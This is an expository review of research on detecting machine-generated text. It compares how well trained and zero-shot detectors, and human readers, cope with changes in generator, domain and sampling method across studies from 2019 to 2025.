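Bakhtin and colleagues had been less interested in the best starting model than in whether a detector keeps working on unfamiliar text. Their detectors give each passage a single number, the energy E, which should be low for human text and high for machine text. Training pushes human passages below zero and machine passages above it. In the standard form of this training, the energy corresponds to a probability:

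P(human) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^E)

An energy of −2 therefore means an 88% chance that a person wrote the passage, and an energy of +2 means 12%.

For the machine examples, Bakhtin and colleagues had a language model rewrite the last 20 or 40 tokens of human passages. A second model, working from right to left, rewrote the openings of other passages. When a passage had several fake versions, training used the one with the lowest energy, meaning the most convincing fake.

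They first changed the generator's architecture while keeping Wikipedia as the source. One generator was a transformer, like GPT-2, and the other was a convolutional network.

| Detector's training text | Tested on convolutional text | Tested on transformer text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Transformer | 86.5% | 87.9% |

Neither the detector trained on transformer text nor the one trained on convolutional text transfers noticeably better to the other generator. On convolutional text, the transformer-trained detector scores 6.4 points lower than the detector trained on that text. On transformer text, the convolutional-trained detector scores 6.7 points lower than its counterpart. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training on transformer text gives a more robust detector, since its accuracy falls by only 1.4 points when it is tested on convolutional text. But that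 comparison doesn't account for convolutional text being easier to detect.

Changing the subject matter worsened detection far more. In these tests, both the human passages and the generator's training data came from a new collection.

| Detector's training text | Books | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
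| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

Training on all three collections restored the accuracy, and a larger detector built from RoBERTa reached 94.1% on both books and news. However, this only shows that one detector can cover several subjects it was trained on. When the researchers trained on two collections and tested on the third, accuracy was between 68.3% and 73.6%, at most three points higher than when they trained on only the more useful of the two.

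Detectors trained on all three collections were then tested on text from GPT-2, which had learned from different data. The smaller detector was 82.2% accurate on GPT-2 small and 73.8% on GPT-2 medium, while the larger one was 86.0% and 73.3% accurate. Accuracy was about 65% on text from a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, seven times the size of the one used to train the detectors, even though it had learned from the same news collection as they had.

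Further training on GPT-2's own samples greatly improved detection. The RoBERTa-based detector was 90.2% accurate on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 when trained on samples from only the smallest. Training it on the largest model's samples raised accuracy to 95.0%.

### Why random text can look human

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested their detectors on text that was neither human writing nor normal model output. Blocks of random text got a lower energy than real text, meaning the detectors rated them as more human-like. Replacing words in real passages, or swapping neighbouring words, also lowered the energy, especially near the beginning and end, where the machine-written parts had been during training. In some cases, changing a few names reversed the classification.

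A classifier only has to separate the two sets of texts it trains on, so it did not have to learn what makes writing human, which would have been harder. Here it learned the regularities of text from one kind of generator and treated any text without them as human.

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a language model could catch the nonsense, because it gives random text a very low probability. They designed the energy score to work alongside such a model. On its own, though, the score is a flawed detector because a forger can lower it by damaging the text.

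The same reliance on familiar patterns causes errors on ordinary text. Pu and colleagues trained a BERT detector on GPT-2 text and WebText, and its F1 score fell from 88.8 to between 14.1 and 65.9 on text from three commercial services and a GPT-3 bot on Reddit. Further training on ten human and ten machine examples from each new source raised the score to between 68.9 and 85.3. This remedy needs few examples, but someone has to notice the new source and confirm which of its texts are human and which are machine-written.

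A new source of human writing can reduce a detector's accuracy just as much. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on text that Meta's Llama 3.2 generated with a mixture of sampling settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on every setting. When they replaced the BBC news in the test with news articles from a general web collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. The machine texts were unchanged, so the extra errors must have been human articles flagged as machine-written. If the test was half human and half machine text, the detector wrongly flagged about half of the new human articles.

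## How the sampling method changes what machines and people detect

A detector can also fail when the model and subject stay the same and only the sampling method changes. The sampling method also affects how well people detect generated text, and the text that fools them most is sometimes the easiest for a machine to detect.

### Why truncated and untruncated text both leave traces

A generator is never trained on its own mistakes, a mismatch between training and generation known as exposure bias. Zellers and colleagues measured its effect by using Grover-Mega to score how predictable articles were at each position. Articles sampled without truncation were less predictable than human ones, and the gap widened with length, which suggests that the text was drifting away from human language. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 made the articles more predictable and limited the drift.

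Truncation leaves a different trace, the missing tail. The longer a human text is, the less likely it is to stay inside the nucleus by chance, as the pⁿ formula shows for p = 0.96:

| Length in tokens | Chance that a human text stays inside the nucleus |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

This calculation assumes that each human token falls inside the nucleus with probability p, independently of the others. The probability is about right, since Garcés Arias and colleagues found that nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 would exclude 3.9% of human tokens. This is a little under 5% because the probabilities of the kept tokens usually add up to slightly more than p. Independence is less realistic because unusual tokens probably cluster, for example in passages full of names, so more human texts would stay entirely inside the nucleus than the table suggests. Even so,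 few articles of several hundred tokens should do so.

A trained classifier has to learn where the nucleus ends from examples, which is harder when less of the tail is missing. Zellers and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0 and found that detection was hardest between about 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the detector. Below that range the missing tail is easier to notice, and near 1.0 the drift makes the text easier to detect.

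Crowdworkers also rated articles that Grover-Mega had written at p = 0.96. Three workers scored each article from 1 to 3, and there were 100 articles of each kind (human and machine versions of both mainstream news and propaganda). Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19 for trustworthiness, and Grover's articles from the same metadata averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored lower than the originals. Workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style, and did not have to guess whether a machine had written it. Because all the machine articles used one sampling setting, the ratings can't show whether a different setting would have been more or less convincing.

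### The same text in front of people and machines

Ippolito and colleagues made that comparison with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They generated text with top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and untruncated sampling. For each method they paired 250,000 generated samples with 250,000 excerpts of WebText, then removed anything shorter than 192 tokens, which left just over 200,000 of each. They cut the excerpts to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens, and trained a separate BERT classifier for each combination of length, sampling method and whether the text started with a human-written token.

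The human test used 150 excerpts of WebText and 50 from each sampling method. Readers guessed after seeing 16 tokens, then revised their guess each time they saw more of the excerpt, up to 192 tokens. Crowdworkers were right only about half the time, even with the full excerpt. University students, who had first gone through ten examples as a group, were right 71.4% of the time. Among the ten students who rated at least 26 excerpts, accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%.

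| Sampling method | BERT accuracy | BERT AUC | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 0.99 | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 0.89 | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 0.92 | 71% |

In 192-token excerpts that began with one human-written token, top-k text was the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for the students.

Ippolito and colleagues explain the difference by what each judge notices. People notice errors of meaning. Students correctly flagged a nucleus sample that described Atlanta as the finance and information hub of the nation's capital, for instance. Top-k sampling prevents many such errors, but it also makes common words too common, which readers rarely notice. The 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of top-k text, while human text and the other two kinds of machine text needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. (The caption to the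 relevant plot, however, refers only to the first generated token.)

Word counts alone are enough to detect this. Clark, Radford and Wu, who documented OpenAI's simple classifier, found that top-k text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 74% on untruncated text but only from 97% to 93% on top-k text. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but top-k sampling still removes the rare words.

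Part of the top-k signal comes from how the text starts. Without any opening text, the first token of every top-k sample must be one of the same 40, and a classifier given only two tokens could reach about 90% accuracy. Starting each sample with a single token from a human text lowered this to about 65%, and lowered accuracy on 192-token excerpts by 6 points. Accuracy on the other methods changed much less, because nucleus sampling was already choosing its first token from an average of 3,075 candidates. OpenAI's published samples had no human opening, so tests on them probably overstate somewhat how easy top-k text is to detect in ordinary use, where someone supplies a prompt.

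### How well the trade-off holds up

Ippolito and colleagues report that as a sampling method allows more unlikely words, people generally get better at detecting the text and machines get worse. Their results support this mainly when top-k is compared with nucleus and untruncated sampling. Under this trend, students should have found untruncated text the easiest to detect, but they did better on nucleus text. BERT's accuracy was slightly lower on untruncated text than on nucleus text, consistent with the trend, but its AUC was higher. The AUC result fits Grover's finding that text is hardest to detect with a little truncation.

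The student results are also less precise than they look. Each accuracy figure averages performance on machine excerpts with performance on human excerpts from the same pool, so the 13-point difference between top-k and nucleus text implies a difference of about 26 points in how often students recognised the machine excerpts. With roughly 75 student ratings per method, a difference of up to about 16 points in that rate could easily be chance. The difference between top-k and nucleus is larger than that, but untruncated text differs from top-k by only about 14 points and from nucleus by about 12. The true margin of error is probably wider, since several students often rated the same excerpt.

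With stronger detectors, top-k text is no longer consistently easier for machines to detect than untruncated text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based detector on OpenAI's published samples from the 774-million-parameter model, and it was 99.4% accurate on untruncated text and 96.5% on top-k text. Untruncated text was also easier to detect at the other three model sizes. OpenAI's own RoBERTa detector did better on top-k text, but only by about a point (99.3% against 98.2%). Both detectors were given longer texts than Ippolito and colleagues' 192-token excerpts. Given enough text and the right training examples, a good classifier can detect either kind, so top-k's disadvantage matters most for short texts and simple detectors.

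### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar sampling method

A classifier usually won't have been trained on text generated with the forger's exact settings. Ippolito and colleagues tested their BERT classifiers on text from sampling methods they hadn't been trained on, and Solaiman and colleagues did the same with RoBERTa. All the results below are for text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2.

| Training text | Study | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
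|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Ippolito and colleagues | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Top-k | Solaiman and colleagues | 99.3% | 77.8% | 50.6% |
| Nucleus | Ippolito and colleagues | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Nucleus | Solaiman and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Untruncated | Ippolito and colleagues | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Untruncated | Solaiman and colleagues | 81.1% | 87.4% | 98.2% |

OpenAI's figures are higher throughout, which is unsurprising given its stronger detector and 510-token texts, but the pattern is much the same. A detector trained on top-k text is useless on untruncated text, while one trained on nucleus text works reasonably well on all three sampling methods. OpenAI got similar results with the largest GPT-2. A detector trained on that model's top-k text was 50.2% accurate on the model's untruncated text, and one trained on its nucleus text was between 94.4% and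 96.4% accurate on all three methods.

An accuracy of 43.8% is worse than guessing. On a balanced test, it means the detector flagged human excerpts as machine-written about 12 percentage points more often than it flagged untruncated machine excerpts. The probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the texts may explain this. Clark and colleagues, like Holtzman and colleagues, found that top-k text was more probable than human text and untruncated text was less probable. A classifier trained on top-k text can learn to treat predictable writing as machine-written, and it would then rate untruncated text as more human than human writing because untruncated text is less predictable.

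Nucleus text at p = 0.96 is probably better training material because its word frequencies are close to those of human text, so a classifier has to learn other differences. OpenAI's nucleus samples were also more varied because their thresholds ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, which covers everything from heavy truncation to almost none.

Bakhtin and colleagues' results show the same weakness in a detector whose training examples were all produced with top-k sampling, none of them by GPT-2. It was 79–93% accurate on GPT-2's top-k text, depending on the size of the model, but only 55–66% accurate on untruncated text. Much of its apparent ability to recognise a new generator came from recognising top-k sampling.

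One remedy is to train the detector on text from several sampling methods. Solaiman and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, including on text from fine-tuned models. Ippolito and colleagues found a less clear benefit. Their detector trained on mixed text had an accuracy of 88.7% on top-k text, 74.2% on nucleus text and 72.2% on untruncated text, but training on nucleus text alone gave better results on both nucleus and untruncated text.

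### Thirty-seven settings on a newer model

Dubois and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with a much wider range of settings. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. These included the methods tested in 2019, temperatures above 1, and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again.

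They tested two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Binoculars compares how surprising a text is with how surprising a language model would expect it to be:

score = (average surprise of the actual tokens) ÷ (average surprise expected from a second model's predictions)

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Tokens that are less surprising than expected in their context suggest machine text. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison but estimates and scales it differently.

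| Sampling setting | Binoculars, AUC | Fast-DetectGPT, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Both detectors did well on ordinary truncated text and failed when the generator chose surprising words. Binoculars' AUC near 0 at temperature 1.3 means that its scores were reversed, so it still separated the two sets of texts almost perfectly. Dubois and colleagues point out that adding a second cut-off, to flag texts that are too surprising, would fix this. It would do little for Fast-DetectGPT with the repetition penalty, because the AUC of 0.44 there reflects overlapping scores.

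Text generated at the most extreme settings is also unlikely to pass for careful writing, although Dubois and colleagues did not test human readers. They describe the output at high temperatures as nonsensical, with grammatical errors and sudden changes of language. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged 14 for the human texts, 612 at temperature 1.1 and over 14,000 at temperature 1.3. The repetition penalty of 1.05 is a more realistic concern, since it defeated both detectors while raising perplexity only to 108.

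Classifiers handled these settings much better once they were trained on examples of them. A RoBERTa detector trained on a mixture of all 37 settings was at least 95% accurate on each. As in 2019, detectors trained on a narrower set did poorly on some of the settings left out. Detectors trained on text from temperatures above 1 averaged 54% on top-k text, and detectors trained on nucleus text averaged 61% on text from those high temperatures.

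This time the best single method to train on was untruncated text, which had transferred badly to top-k text for Ippolito and colleagues. Detectors trained on it now scored between 87% and 99% on every family of settings. Dubois and colleagues found that detectors generally transferred well when their training text came from settings that practitioners recommend for quality, such as a p close to 1 or a high k. Those settings also tend to bring the variety of vocabulary closer to that of human writing. This supports the explanation for nucleus sampling's advantage in 2019, since a detector trained on text close to human writing can't rely on one crude difference that reverses when the settings change.

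### What later studies of readers found

Ippolito and colleagues suspected that p would have to be much lower than 0.96 for readers to find nucleus-sampled text clearly more human than untruncated text. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues tested lower values in *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), using a game for students on an artificial intelligence course. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where the writing changed from a person's to a machine's. They earned five points for choosing the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for guessing too early.

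With text from the largest GPT-2, players scored significantly higher at p = 1.0 than at p = 0.4 or p = 0, where the program always picks the top candidate. In a later round of the game using short stories, p = 1.0 again gave the highest average score for both GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, though by small margins. These results support the human side of the trade-off, but the comparison is not quite the same as in the earlier study because Dugan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.2 to all the text. On Llama 3.2, penalties of that strength often produced nonsense, so the p = 1.0 passages may have been easier to spot than ordinary untruncated text.

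Low values of p make text easier for automatic detectors to identify. Binoculars, for example, had an AUC of 0.99 or higher on Llama text at p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The trade-off is therefore more convincing between heavily truncated and untruncated text than between p = 0.96 and p = 1.0, the two settings Ippolito and colleagues compared.

Text that is easier for machines to detect is not necessarily better to read. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared 300 human quality ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with a classifier's estimate of how likely each text was to be machine-written. The correlation was 0.097 and not statistically significant. With a sample of that size, a weak link remains possible but a strong one is unlikely. The repetitive output of beam search was the easiest to detect and had the lowest average rating, 2.00 compared with 3.26 for human text.
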